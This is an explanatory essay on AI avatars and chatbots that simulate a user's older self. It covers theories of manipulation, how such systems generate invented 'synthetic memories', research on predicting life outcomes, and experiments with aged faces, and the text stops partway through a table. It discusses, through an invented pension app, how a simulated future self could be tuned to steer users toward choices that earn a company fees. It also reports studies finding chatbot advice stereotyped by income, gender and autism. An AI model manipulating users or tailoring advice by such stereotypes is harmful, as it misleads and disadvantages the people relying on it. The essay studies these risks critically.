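# AI Simulations of a User's Future Self: Evidence, Autonomy and Manipulation

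## What a simulated future self is, and what counts as manipulation

A simulated future self is an image, avatar or chatbot that represents the user at an older age. Researchers have built these simulations to help people save money, study harder or choose between careers. A company could use the same software to steer people towards choices that benefit the company, so anyone judging these systems needs some idea of where help ends and manipulation begins.

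In an invented example, Ana is 30 and pays €100 a month into a pension through a phone app. One evening the app offers her a conversation with herself at 65. She uploads a selfie, reads a paragraph aloud so the software can copy her voice, and answers questions about her family, her work and where she would like to live. A minute later, a grey-haired woman with Ana's face appears on the screen and speaks in Ana's voice. She describes her small house near the coast, visits from her sister's children, and never having to count the money at the end of the month. She says she has all this because she raised her pension contribution that evening. A language model has just made up this story from Ana's answers. An invented first-person life story of this kind is called a synthetic memory. When the conversation ends, the app shows a slider, and Ana raises her monthly contribution from €100 to €250.

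The company behind the app charges a yearly fee of 0.5% of Ana's savings. Her decision adds €1,800 a year to those savings, so after 35 years, ignoring investment growth and the fees themselves, the company collects about €315 a year more from her than it otherwise would. Ana may well be glad of the money at 65. But the company didn't show her a simulation of herself at 65 in which she had kept paying €100 and spent the difference on a master's degree.

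According to the UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self*, the researchers behind one recent system acknowledge that somebody could program a simulated future self to promote specific investments.

### From letters to talking avatars

Before there was software to simulate a future self, psychologists asked people to write letters to their future selves, and sometimes to write back as those selves. *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which students who wrote both letters came to feel more connected to their future selves than students who wrote only the first. Letters depend on the writer's imagination, so researchers looked for ways to show people their future selves. One was age progression, software that alters a photograph to show how the person might look when older. Another was virtual reality. In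 one study, convicted offenders met an aged avatar of themselves and switched back and forth between its point of view and their own. Pataranutaporn and colleagues built a text chatbot with the user's aged photograph as its profile picture, and scripted it to use phrases like "when I was your age" so that the two selves would seem continuous. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) animated the aged portrait and gave it the user's cloned voice. Ana's app is roughly their system with a payment slider added.

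Most of this work is meant to increase future self-continuity, which is how similar, vivid and positive a person's future self seems to them now. Researchers measure it by questionnaire. *The effect of future self-continuity on intertemporal decision making* describes a version with ten questions, four on similarity and three each on vividness and positivity, which people answer on a seven-point scale. For instance, they rate how similar their thoughts will be in ten years' time, or how vividly they can imagine their family relationships then. The score measures how a person feels about the future self they have in mind, not whether that future will happen. Ana could score very high because she pictures herself in a house that she will never own.

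### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Autonomy means governing one's own choices by reasons and values one can endorse on reflection. It can't require freedom from influence, since nobody has that. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) use the philosopher Joseph Raz's description of an autonomous person as "part author" of their own life.

They use the example of a car dealership to distinguish the related terms persuasion, coercion and deception. The manager wants her sales team to work late in summer. She can argue that commissions will go up because shoppers stay out longer on summer evenings, or she can offer overtime pay. Both count as persuasion in the narrow sense, because she openly gives her staff something to weigh and leaves the decision to them. If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, she is coercing them, because she has removed every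 acceptable option except hers, though they still understand what they are choosing and why. If she makes the threat without having the power to sack anyone, she is deceiving them instead, because she has caused them to believe something false about their options without changing the options themselves.

Nudging is gentler than any of the manager's threats. The behavioural economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term. It means arranging a choice so that people predictably choose differently, without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. The usual example is a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level.

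Manipulation is much harder to define. Roughly, it is influence that works by misusing or bypassing a person's judgement, but philosophers disagree about what exactly makes influence manipulative. Quite different parts of Ana's evening matter depending on which account one uses.

### What makes an influence manipulative

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason altogether is too narrow. It would cover subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message flashes past too quickly to notice and the viewer buys a Coke without having thought about it (the real effect is probably much weaker), but hardly anything in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that it would exclude guilt trips and nagging, because the victim is thinking the whole time. Expanding the definition to any non-rational influence makes it too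 broad, since it would then include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a date.

Gorin (2014) raises a more damaging objection in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, arguing that a manipulator can use only good arguments. In his example, James stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques, who believes in God and is convinced that without God he would have no reason to go on living. James finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who reflects on them calmly, accepts them, and kills himself. James's plan relies on his cousin's reason and never bypasses it.

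On the bypassing view, whether Ana was manipulated would depend on whether she thought about what else €150 a month could buy before she touched the slider, or whether the face and the voice led her to decide before she got that far. If Gorin is right, she could have been manipulated even if she thought it all through.

Robert Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as trickery. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls it the most influential account, although he rejects it. According to Noggle, beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards to meet. A belief should be true, a desire should be for something the person has reason to want, and an emotion should fit the situation. A manipulator makes them fall short of these standards. Iago does this to Othello, who ends up with false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and emotions that his real situation doesn't justify.

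Noggle defines the proper settings as the ones the influencer believes are right, much as lying means saying what you yourself believe is false. Suppose the app's designers sincerely think that 30-year-olds worry too little about old age. If their avatar frightens Ana a bit, it moves her towards what they regard as the right amount of fear, so by Noggle's definition they have not tricked her, even if they are wrong about the amount. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard, and would have to work out how much fear a person in Ana's position ought to feel. Under either standard, one would also check Ana's beliefs, especially whether she took the house on the coast for a forecast. Poonsiriwong and colleagues stress that their avatars are "simulations, not prophecies", but a company with a fee at stake might emphasise this less.

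Klenk's counterexamples to the view that manipulation is trickery include a politician who doesn't care about the environment but knows that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins. The voters have reached a reasonable conclusion for good reasons, but she still seems to have manipulated them. In another example, a husband who cooks terribly tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." She can give in without believing or feeling anything inappropriate.

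The husband is applying pressure, which some philosophers treat as the defining feature of manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing about medical consent in 1986, describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor has made it clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The doctor has neither convinced nor coerced the patient, who could refuse with only some awkwardness. Pressure can't be a complete definition of manipulation, because Iago manipulates Othello without it. But most of the view's supporters claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate and accept that trickery is another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Noggle tries to cover both in his 2025 "Mistake Account", which holds that a manipulator induces a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty belief or emotion, or it may be acting against one's own better judgement, as people do under pressure.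 But people who give in to pressure may not be acting against their better judgement, since the patient may simply have decided that refusing the drug was not worth a quarrel.

In Ana's case, the question would be whether the app makes it unpleasant for her to say no. Perhaps the older woman's face falls when Ana leaves the slider at €100, or the app brings the woman back every evening until Ana moves it. Disappointing one's own aged face might matter more than annoying a doctor, or it might just feel silly.

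Susser and colleagues instead argue that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They compare two evenings for someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. On the first, friends openly tempt the drinker with the finest martinis, and the drinker gives in. On the second, different friends, who know the drinker worries about gaining weight, share articles online about the calories in alcohol. The drinker stays sober and never learns that the friends planned it. Susser and colleagues call only the second evening manipulation, even though it ends better, because on the first the drinker could see what the friends were doing and take it into account.

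An influence can be open, in Susser and colleagues' sense, without a full explanation of the psychology. Sunstein asked whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain why they work. Susser and colleagues answer that people can rely on assumptions that are usually correct, and any smoker can guess what the pictures are for. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to put them there, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, the usual assumption would be false and smokers would be right to feel manipulated. Ana probably assumes that the conversation is there to help her plan for old age. On this view, it matters whether she knows about the fee, and whether she could easily find out if the company picked that life story for its effect on the slider.

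The standard objection is that much manipulation happens openly. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) gives examples. A father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes to New York, until she cancels the trip. Zaire, a marketing expert who is nearing 30 and has no plans for children, knows exactly why she keeps seeing adverts for baby products, but starts to have doubts anyway. Susser and colleagues reply that people who can't resist open guilt trips or temptations have been coerced, while those who could resist but don't have acted on bad reasons. Neither description seems to fit Zaire well.

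Klenk also argues that if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's vanity stops being a manipulator once the buyer sees through him, even though his behavior hasn't changed. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this because they also describe "manipulative practices", strategies that one should expect to result in manipulation, and the salesman is using such a strategy whether or not it works. This answer doesn't help them with the case of Zaire.

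Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. He gives two conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient: the manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they may have for it. The reasons can be excellent, so the definition covers an insincere politician who makes good arguments but would have used bad ones just as readily if they had won more votes.

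Klenk's account also shifts attention from Ana's mind to how the company designed the simulation. If the designers tried out ten life stories and kept the one that moved the slider furthest, without asking whether it showed users anything about their own finances, they would be careless in Klenk's sense, even if the story happened to be sensible. A team that started from what Ana needs to know about her pension, then looked for a vivid way to explain it, would not be careless in this sense.

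The problem with this account is its breadth. Klenk accepts that parents who get a small child to act by whatever means work best are manipulating the child. An applicant who wears a good suit to an interview seems to count as manipulating the interviewer too. Klenk replies that manipulation, as he defines it, is morally neutral, and that parents are often right to do it. Anyone who understands the word as a criticism will find that hard to accept.

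Ana's case is more complicated because nobody at the company wrote the sentences she heard. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, report that most philosophers think a manipulator must be able to form intentions. If software can't, the language model is at most an instrument, and only the people who built the app could have manipulated her. A few philosophers, such as Kate Manne, allow that someone can manipulate without realising it, which would make good intentions a weaker defence for the designers.

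Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen both think no definition of manipulation will ever fit all the cases, and they may be right. Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features that an influence can have to a greater or lesser degree. Even an agreed definition wouldn't settle whether what the company did was permissible, because manipulation is not always wrong. In Allen Wood's example, a politician silences a heckler by skilful manipulation when he could have called security to remove him. Instead of arguing over the word, Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable. Three tests do something like this for simulated future selves.

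An influence is legitimate under the consent test if the person validly agreed to it. It is legitimate under the transparency test if the person can see that it is happening, how it works and whose aim it serves. It is legitimate under the outcome test if it leaves the person better off, usually by their own judgement.

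## How an AI future self is built, and how much it can know

The two best-documented systems are Future You, a text chatbot built by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, and the talking avatars built by Poonsiriwong and colleagues. The avatars show people aged 18 to 28 lives that might follow from a decision they are facing. Both teams are centred on the MIT Media Lab and include co-authors from KASIKORN Labs, part of a Thai banking group.

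### From questionnaire to conversation

Future You users first enter their name, age, pronouns, location and the people who matter most to them. They then describe a low point, a turning point and something they are proud of, followed by the career, finances and family life they would like at 60. They can type whatever they want, though each box contains a sample answer in grey. Users of the life-path system first enter a decision they are unsure about, in the form "Should I do A or B?", and then answer similar questions about life in 30 years' time. The designers have already made some choices for the user. Both questionnaires ask what people want in future rather than what they expect, and the life-path one reduces a possibly complicated decision to two options.

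A language model then turns the answers into a synthetic memory. In Future You, software pastes them into a template that states as fact that the user is now 60, has succeeded in the career they hoped for and is ready to "give definitive advice". The software adds further questions on each topic, and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, writes a memory in reply to each one. In the example Pataranutaporn and colleagues give, a user would like to teach biology at a high school in Boston, and the model makes up a struggling student who finally passed the class and a field trip to a nature reserve.

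For the life-path avatars, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a separate life story for each option. Each story must cover concrete achievements, everyday feelings and a sense of purpose, and must turn out well. One sample narrator has published 15 papers and earned tenure. The system can also write a life the user never proposed. For example, someone torn between medicine and engineering who mentions loving teaching might meet a future self who is a professor of bioengineering.

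According to Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, the team showed only positive futures because imagining negative ones can increase distress. That seems fair to the volunteers, but it also means that when participants asked their avatars about regrets, the answers drew on a story written to end happily. Anne Wilson, a social psychologist, told Science News that a chatbot could help people by making attainable goals easier to picture, or hinder them by encouraging fantasies they can't attain.

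Future You sends the user's portrait to StyleCLIP, an image-editing model that adds wrinkles and white hair to the face within seconds. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used Google's Nano Banana to add 30 years and gave each avatar a background that matched the decision, such as a clinic for a would-be doctor. Neither team describes giving the image software any information about health or habits, so the designers decide how well the user has aged.

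Only the life-path system has a voice. Software from the speech company ElevenLabs clones it from a recording of the user. The team describes no step that ages the voice, so the avatar looks about 50 but sounds like someone in their twenties. A program called LivePortrait turns the picture into two video clips, one of the avatar listening and one of it talking. The listening clip plays by default, so the avatar looks equally attentive whatever the user says.

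The language model makes up its replies during the conversation, using the synthetic memory as background. The designers script the start. The life-path avatar opens with a line such as "Hi, I'm you from 30 years in the future" and offers to explain how things turned out. If the user is silent for 20 seconds, it says something reassuring. Future You prompts its character to mention briefly that the future might be different, and then to tell the "happiest stories" about the user's family. A pension company could add one line to a template like this so that each customer hears a different, quite personal story in which their future self raised their pension contributions at 30.

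### How well anyone can predict a life

The story comes from the user's answers, the designers' instructions and whatever patterns the language model learned in training, not from a forecast. A company might try to add a real forecast, and sociologists have tested how accurate one could be.

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a long-running study of American children born around 2000. Entrants received thousands of facts about each child's life up to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including grades, perseverance and material hardship in the household (*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025). *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that 160 teams took part and that even the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark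 model.

Researchers score such predictions with R², which is 0 for a model no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 for a model that is always right. The best R² for grades was 0.19. Because R² is based on squared errors, the typical error was only about 10% smaller than if one had guessed the average every time.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They split the error into two parts. If Y is a child's grade average, X is everything in the data about that child and f(X) is the prediction, then:

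E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The term with Var(Y | X) is irreducible error, which exists because children who look identical in the data still end up with different grades. The remaining term is learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average grade for children with the same data. A better algorithm can reduce only the learning error.

The interviews showed some sources of the irreducible error. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood with married, employed parents. After the last survey that entrants could use, her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to fail at school. A boy called Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75, apparently because he attended online school from the basement that term and played video games there. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered.

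Collecting more facts would help with some cases, but it would also make it harder for an algorithm to learn from them. The Challenge had 12,942 variables per child. Even if each were a yes-or-no question, there would be far more possible combinations of answers than people who have ever lived, so an algorithm can't simply look up what happened to similar children. Some facts also can't be collected in time. No questionnaire could have recorded the death of Bella's father before it happened, and even if Ana tells her app about her sister, she can't tell it in advance that she will lose her job at 41.

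Newer work with the same data confirms the result on a much larger scale. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, predicted 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model was no better than guessing the average. The chosen models also barely beat models that used a single variable. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including height (R² of about 0.6) and household income (0.53).

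Ana's life might be easier to predict than a teenager's. Cantrell and colleagues found a median R² of 0.11 for outcomes about parents only, compared with 0.02 for outcomes about the child only. But they predicted six years ahead, and Ana's app predicts 35, which leaves far more time for unforeseen events. They also used standard machine-learning methods and leave open how newer ones would perform.

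One of these newer methods improves on earlier models. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on the recorded lives of about 65,000 people in a German survey. The model was given a life up to some point and had to predict the next event, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis, and the age at which it happened. It got both right 35.3% of the time, against 15.0% for the best competing method. Most of the improvement was in timing, since the figures for the type of event alone were 61.6% and 58.2%. When asked when a particular future event would happen, the model was wrong by 4.23 years on average. These results make a rough outline of an adult life look more predictable than the Fragile Families results suggest, but the model is still far from predicting details such as a small house near the coast.

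Asking people about their plans seems worthwhile. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) compared survey data with Dutch population registers. Cantrell and colleagues explain that the much smaller survey gave better predictions largely because it asked people whether they intended to have children. But births remained hard to predict with either source.

Language models also have trouble reproducing people as they are now. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in personality questionnaires as particular individuals would. Many configurations stayed close to the population average, which can look like success because most people are near enough to the average that the errors are small. GPT-4 did best, though only for some traits. Researchers can at least check a simulation of someone's present self against that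 person's own answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a method that also accounts for how consistently people answer the same questions two weeks apart. Researchers can't check a simulation of Ana at 65 this way until she is 65.

### Why an invented memory seems more certain than it is

A forecast can include its own uncertainty. A pension statement, for example, might give Ana a range of possible incomes at 65, with a probability for each. But when a language model writes a guess about her future in the past tense, the guess reads like testimony from someone who was there. Such testimony doesn't naturally include probabilities, because people remember what happened.

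Each detail the model adds makes the story less likely to come true, but usually makes it feel more real. Suppose Ana has a 50% chance of owning the house, a 50% chance of regular visits from her sister's children and a 50% chance of never worrying about money. If these are independent, her chance of getting all three is 12.5%. She also can't judge how likely the story is by how fluent it is, because a language model describes unlikely lives as fluently as likely ones.

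The story may also seem accurate because so much of it came from the user. Ana had told the app where she would like to live, so she could easily take the house near the coast as a sign that the system understands her. It does in the sense that it has recorded what she wants, but it has no information about whether she will get it.

Both MIT teams took some care over this. Future You tells users beforehand that they will be chatting with a simulation, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend repeated reminders, such as "This is one possible future, not a prediction". They also want users to be able to correct a story or ask for a new one. These measures are sensible, but a general warning applies equally to every sentence, so it can't help Ana tell which parts of the story are more likely. She could correct the avatar if she hated the sea, but she doesn't know what houses will cost in 35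 years, so she couldn't correct it about that.

### Digital life models

In *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices*, the philosophers Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) propose something closer to a forecast, a personalised AI simulation of how someone's life might unfold under different conditions. They are especially interested in choices that change the person who makes them, as having a child often does. A digital life model would help someone understand how likely various outcomes are and their "expected subjective value", meaning how good each outcome would be for that person, weighted by its probability. Ana could compare the range of lives that might follow a master's degree with the range that might follow a larger pension contribution, whereas the MIT systems give her one story per option and no probabilities.

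Register and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles to building a digital life model. It would have to capture a person's complex psychology and how the person and their surroundings affect each other. Ana's choice of city, for example, would change whom she meets, and those people would change what she does next. The model would also have to predict how her values change, since she might dread living alone at 30 and enjoy it at 65. Someone would still have to decide whether her preferences at 30 or at 65 should count. Register and colleagues list privacy, cultural bias and the risk of improperly shaping users' decisions as ethical concerns.

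They conclude that digital life models, if they worked, could in principle make such decisions more rational and more authentic. The prediction research suggests that over several decades, a model that reported its uncertainty accurately would often produce wide, heavily overlapping ranges for the two options. Ana might learn from them mainly that the choice matters less, or less predictably, than she thought, but they would probably move her less than the grey-haired woman did.

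The philosopher Ruth Chang objects more deeply to treating hard choices as a shortage of information. According to Science News, she thinks a choice is hard when neither option is better overall and they lead to very different lives. More forecasting wouldn't settle such a choice, because the person has to commit to being one kind of person or another. Chang is developing a chatbot that takes users through hours of exercises on whether they can make that commitment. Her argument doesn't rule out digital life models, since people also face choices where they just lack facts, and Ana's pension decision may be partly one of these.

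The accuracy a simulation needs may also depend on its purpose. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, argue that values such as authenticity and transparency should carry different weight in different settings, such as medicine and entertainment. A rough likeness of Ana at 65 could be good enough to entertain guests at a party but too inaccurate to guide a pension decision.

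### Whose future the model writes

When a language model has little information about an individual, it can use what it has learned about similar people. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) gave six recent models profiles of real survey respondents and had them predict each person's life satisfaction from 1 to 10. The predictions varied much less than the real answers but largely kept the pattern of differences between richer and poorer groups. If the same happens in synthetic memories, two users with similar incomes would get futures that are too much alike, while the futures of rich and poor users would still differ.

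There is some evidence of this in advice. Science News reports preliminary research from March 2026 in which a chatbot advised hypothetical higher-income users to dream big and think about long-term benefits, and lower-income users to take fewer risks and concentrate on short-term stability. The article doesn't name the study, but it is very probably *Life's Big Decisions in the Age of AI*, a working paper by Ngangoue, Schotter and Wang (2026), because the date and findings match. They asked ChatGPT about decisions such as marriage, children and education while varying the social background in the prompt. The advice tended to confirm the choices that people in low-income groups already make, but to prompt high-income groups to reconsider theirs. Even when ChatGPT recommended the same choice to both, it gave different reasons.

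The three economists wanted to know whether a chatbot could broaden the advice people get, since friends and neighbours often recommend what everyone around them already does. In their results, it did so mainly for better-off users. Cautious advice isn't always a mistake, because a failed business does more damage to someone without savings. But a user who hears it from their own older self, as a memory of a modest and sensible life, may not realise that a richer user would have heard a bolder story. Ngangoue and colleagues studied advice, so it is still a guess whether synthetic memories differ in the same way, though the questionnaires give a model plenty of clues about social background.

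Researchers have estimated the financial effects of such differences in AI advice. *AI Financial Advice*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, had a representative sample write prompts asking for help with spending and investing, and simulated what would happen if people followed GPT-5.2's answers for life. On the whole, the advice moved people towards what economists recommend, including larger savings buffers. But it also recommended that men and women invest different shares of their money in equities. About two-thirds of this difference arose because men and women wrote different prompts, and the rest came from the gender label alone. MIT Sloan reports that, with income and investment returns held constant, answers to prompts from people with low financial literacy led to nearly $50,000 less wealth at age 60 than answers to prompts from people with high financial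 literacy.

Labels other than income and gender also matter. PsyPost's *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious stereotypical advice* describes similar behaviour when users mention they are autistic.

Better forecasting wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. LifeSentence reproduced the gender wage gap and the fall in mothers' earnings after childbirth because both are in the German data. A forecast for Ana that ignored them would be less accurate. But if her simulated older self recalled earning less after having children, Ana might plan a less ambitious career and help make the forecast come true. The MIT systems avoid this by giving every user a life that turns out well.

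## Why seeing a future self changes choices

A simulated future self can change what people do even if the life it describes never happens. The usual explanation starts from delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer the wait for it. Researchers measure it by offering people choices such as €5 now or €10 in two months. Some discounting makes sense because a promised reward may never arrive, but many people discount more steeply than they think wise. Economists often cite saving too little for retirement as an example.

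### The future self as a stranger

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a boy who starts smoking, hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later. Parfit thought the boy's attitude to his future self was in some ways like his attitude to other people. If Ana is like the boy, paying into her pension feels a bit like sending €100 a month to a stranger. She may send something, but probably less than she would keep for herself.

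*Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues, 2011) reviews some evidence on how people think about their future selves. People tend to explain their future self's behaviour by character instead of circumstances, as they do with other people's behaviour. In a brain-imaging study, thinking about one's future self produced activity similar to thinking about a stranger, and the people whose brain activity differed most between thinking about their present and future selves also discounted future rewards most steeply. People who feel more connected to their future selves have more savings, though this could partly be because a comfortable future is easier to feel connected to.

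Parfit suggested that people might neglect their future selves through "some failure of imagination". Hershfield and colleagues wanted to know whether a picture could make up for this failure, and had several reasons to think it might. People may rarely imagine themselves at 65, or may do so only in words ("I will have enough money to leave to my children") without forming an image. What they do imagine is often vaguer than a picture. They may also regard a computer's picture as more authoritative than their own imagination. This last reason is less reassuring, because the software knows so little about Ana.

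### Four experiments with aged faces

In the first experiment, 50 students put on virtual reality headsets and looked into a virtual mirror for about a minute. Half saw a digital version of their present face, and the other half saw that face aged to about 70. After a short conversation with another person's avatar, they took off the headsets, imagined that they had unexpectedly received $1,000, and divided it among a present for someone special, a retirement fund, a fun and extravagant occasion, and a bank account. Students who had seen their aged face put an average of $172 into the retirement fund, compared with $80 for the others. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.035), which can detect an effect in the predicted direction but not the opposite one.

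The second experiment had only 21 participants. All of them saw an aged face in the mirror, but for some it was their own and for others it belonged to another participant of the same sex and race. They spent three minutes describing how they resembled the person in the mirror. The experimenter then pretended to be surprised that the session had ended early, and offered them some surveys that other researchers were supposedly running. These contained three tasks:

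- choosing between smaller amounts now and larger amounts in 10 to 75 days
- choosing between thousands of dollars now and tens of thousands in 35 to 40 years
- dividing lifetime spending between working life and retirement

Across the three tasks, people who had seen their own aged face were more patient, although the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The experimenters picked one answer from the short-term task at random and paid a third of its value. This was the only choice in the four experiments that involved real money.

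For the third experiment, Hershfield and colleagues built something close to Ana's app. Forty-two students used an online slider to choose how much of their salary to save for retirement, up to 10%. The screen showed estimates of how each choice would affect their income now and in retirement, along with a photograph of the student, either at their present age or at about 65. The aged face grew happier as the student saved more, and the present-day face grew happier as the student saved less. With two outliers removed, students who saw the aged face chose to save 6.76% on average, compared with 5.20% for the others. Because the two groups saw opposite feedback, this gap is probably larger than the one between seeing an aged face and seeing no face.

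In the fourth experiment, 38 American adults aged 18 to 35 used the same slider next to a photograph of themselves with a neutral expression. Those who saw an aged version chose 6.17%, and those who saw a present version chose 4.41%. The first group also felt more similar to their future selves, scoring 4.39 against 3.25 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.057). Statistically, this feeling accounted for much of the difference in saving. That fits the stranger theory, but the experimenters didn't vary the feeling separately from the photograph, so something else about the photograph could have increased both the feeling and the saving.

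All four results point the same way, which is encouraging, but the samples were tiny. *Increasing saving with future self computer aged photos*, a review for Britain's Money and Pensions Service, makes the same criticism, and Hershfield and colleagues call the findings preliminary. They also cite earlier research in which people discounted real and imaginary rewards similarly. Still, a student gives up no real money by putting an imaginary $172 into a retirement fund, whereas Ana has to find another €150 every month.

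### Imagining the future without a picture

Much more evidence exists for episodic future thinking, a related exercise in which people imagine specific events in their own future. A participant might describe a family reunion three years from now, including who is there and what they are eating, and then keep the scene in mind while choosing between money now and more money later.

Ye, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of episodic future thinking on delay discounting*, combined 47 studies and found an average effect of g = 0.52. Hedges' g measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means that the average person who did episodic future thinking was more patient than about 70% of those who didn't. Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, in *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*,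 analysed 48 articles with 3,882 participants and found a similar effect of 0.44. It fell to 0.30 after a correction that estimates how many studies with disappointing results are missing from the literature and fills them in. The two analyses cover the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The effect depends heavily on what people imagine. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.64 for positive events but −0.03 for neutral or negative ones. Rösch and colleagues found that the effect was also stronger when people imagined the event more vividly, and when the event was directly related to the choice, such as spending the delayed money (0.71, against 0.39 for unrelated events). Ana's app gives her a vivid, positive scene related to saving just before she decides how much to save. But the participants in these studies mostly came up with their own events, so the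 figures may not apply to a story written by a language model.

Vivid detail alone doesn't seem to be enough. In *A fragile effect* (Duff, Olsen and colleagues, 2024), people recalled detailed events from their past. This reduced discounting on some measures and against some comparison tasks, but not others.

More patient answers also don't guarantee different behaviour. *Putting prospection into practice* (Brown and Stein, 2022) describes a laboratory study in which the exercise reduced discounting but people ate just as much afterwards, and a 24-week weight-loss trial in which discounting changed but weight loss didn't improve. The overall results on food are better than these two cases suggest. A later meta-analysis, *Episodic future thinking improves intertemporal choice and food choice* (Colton, Connors and colleagues, 2024), found benefits among people with higher weight.

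### Other explanations for the effect

Participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and acted accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. In the first aged-face experiment, students could easily have guessed the purpose when they were asked about a retirement fund just after seeing themselves at 70. The fake surveys in the second experiment were meant to prevent this and may well have done so, but with 21 people the result was too uncertain to show whether demand effects mattered. Research on episodic future thinking provides better evidence. Rösch and colleagues rated how easily participants could have guessed each study's purpose, and found the largest effect (0.53) in the studies where guessing was hardest. Brown and Stein add that the direct tests of demand effects took place online, so their results may not apply to a laboratory or clinic where a researcher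 is in the room.

Novelty is harder to rule out. Hershfield and colleagues concede that their method may have worked partly because it was more engaging than ordinary advice about pensions. The comparison groups used the same headsets and sliders, so the equipment can't explain the results. But seeing your own face at 70 is more interesting than seeing it as it is today, so people may have paid more attention to the decision that followed. If so, the effect should shrink as people get used to the older face, which would matter for an app that shows it to them every month.

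Mood could also be responsible, if seeing wrinkles makes people too gloomy to want an extravagant party. Hershfield and colleagues found no significant difference in negative emotions between the groups in their first experiment. Yeung and Chung (2025) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, in which 203 Hong Kong workers saw either their present photograph or an aged one. The aged photographs caused more negative feelings about the future self, and these feelings made people feel less close to it, whereas the stranger theory requires aged faces to make people feel closer. The workers were 41 on average, about twice the age of Hershfield's students, and perhaps an aged face is more unpleasant to see when that age is only 25 years away.

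Oyserman and Horowitz (2023) think that feeling close to a future self, or picturing it vividly, affects choices only indirectly. Their review of 101 papers, *From possible selves and future selves to current action*, found conflicting results. In some studies people acted more responsibly when they felt close to their future selves, and in others when they felt far away, even among studies that measured closeness with the same set of overlapping circles. They think people act for the future when their future self is on their mind and seems relevant to the choice in front of them, provided they also see the difficulty of acting as a sign that it is worthwhile rather than hopeless.

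Even without seeing a picture of their future selves, people said they would start saving sooner when researchers described retirement as 10,950 days away instead of 30 years away. Those given the number of days felt more connected to their retired selves, though retirement didn't seem more important to them.

Oyserman and Horowitz also point out that most experiments can't settle the dispute, because they usually compare people who see their future self with people who see their present self. The first group has a vivid image, but it is also the only group prompted to think about the future. Settling the dispute would take a third group that thinks about its future self without an image. Hershfield and colleagues didn't have one, and they accept that something as simple as writing a letter might work too. If Oyserman is right, much of the effect on Ana could come from the slider appearing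 straight after the conversation, because this makes her life at 65 something she can act on immediately. A plain question above the slider, asking what she would want at 65, might then work nearly as well as the face and the voice.

### When vividness corrects a choice and when it distorts one

Suppose spending some money now is worth 100 to Ana, and saving it would bring her a later benefit. She multiplies that benefit by a weight, w, which represents how much her older self counts in the decision. She saves if the result is more than 100.

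Her weight is normally 0.6. If she thought about it calmly, she would endorse 0.7. That is still below 1 because she might not live to enjoy the money and may reasonably care somewhat more about her present life. The conversation with her older self raises the weight to 0.9.

| Weight on the later benefit | Later benefit of 150 | Later benefit of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (before the simulation) | 90: she spends | 72: she spends |
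| 0.7 (on reflection) | 105: she saves | 84: she spends |
| 0.9 (after the simulation) | 135: she saves | 108: she saves |

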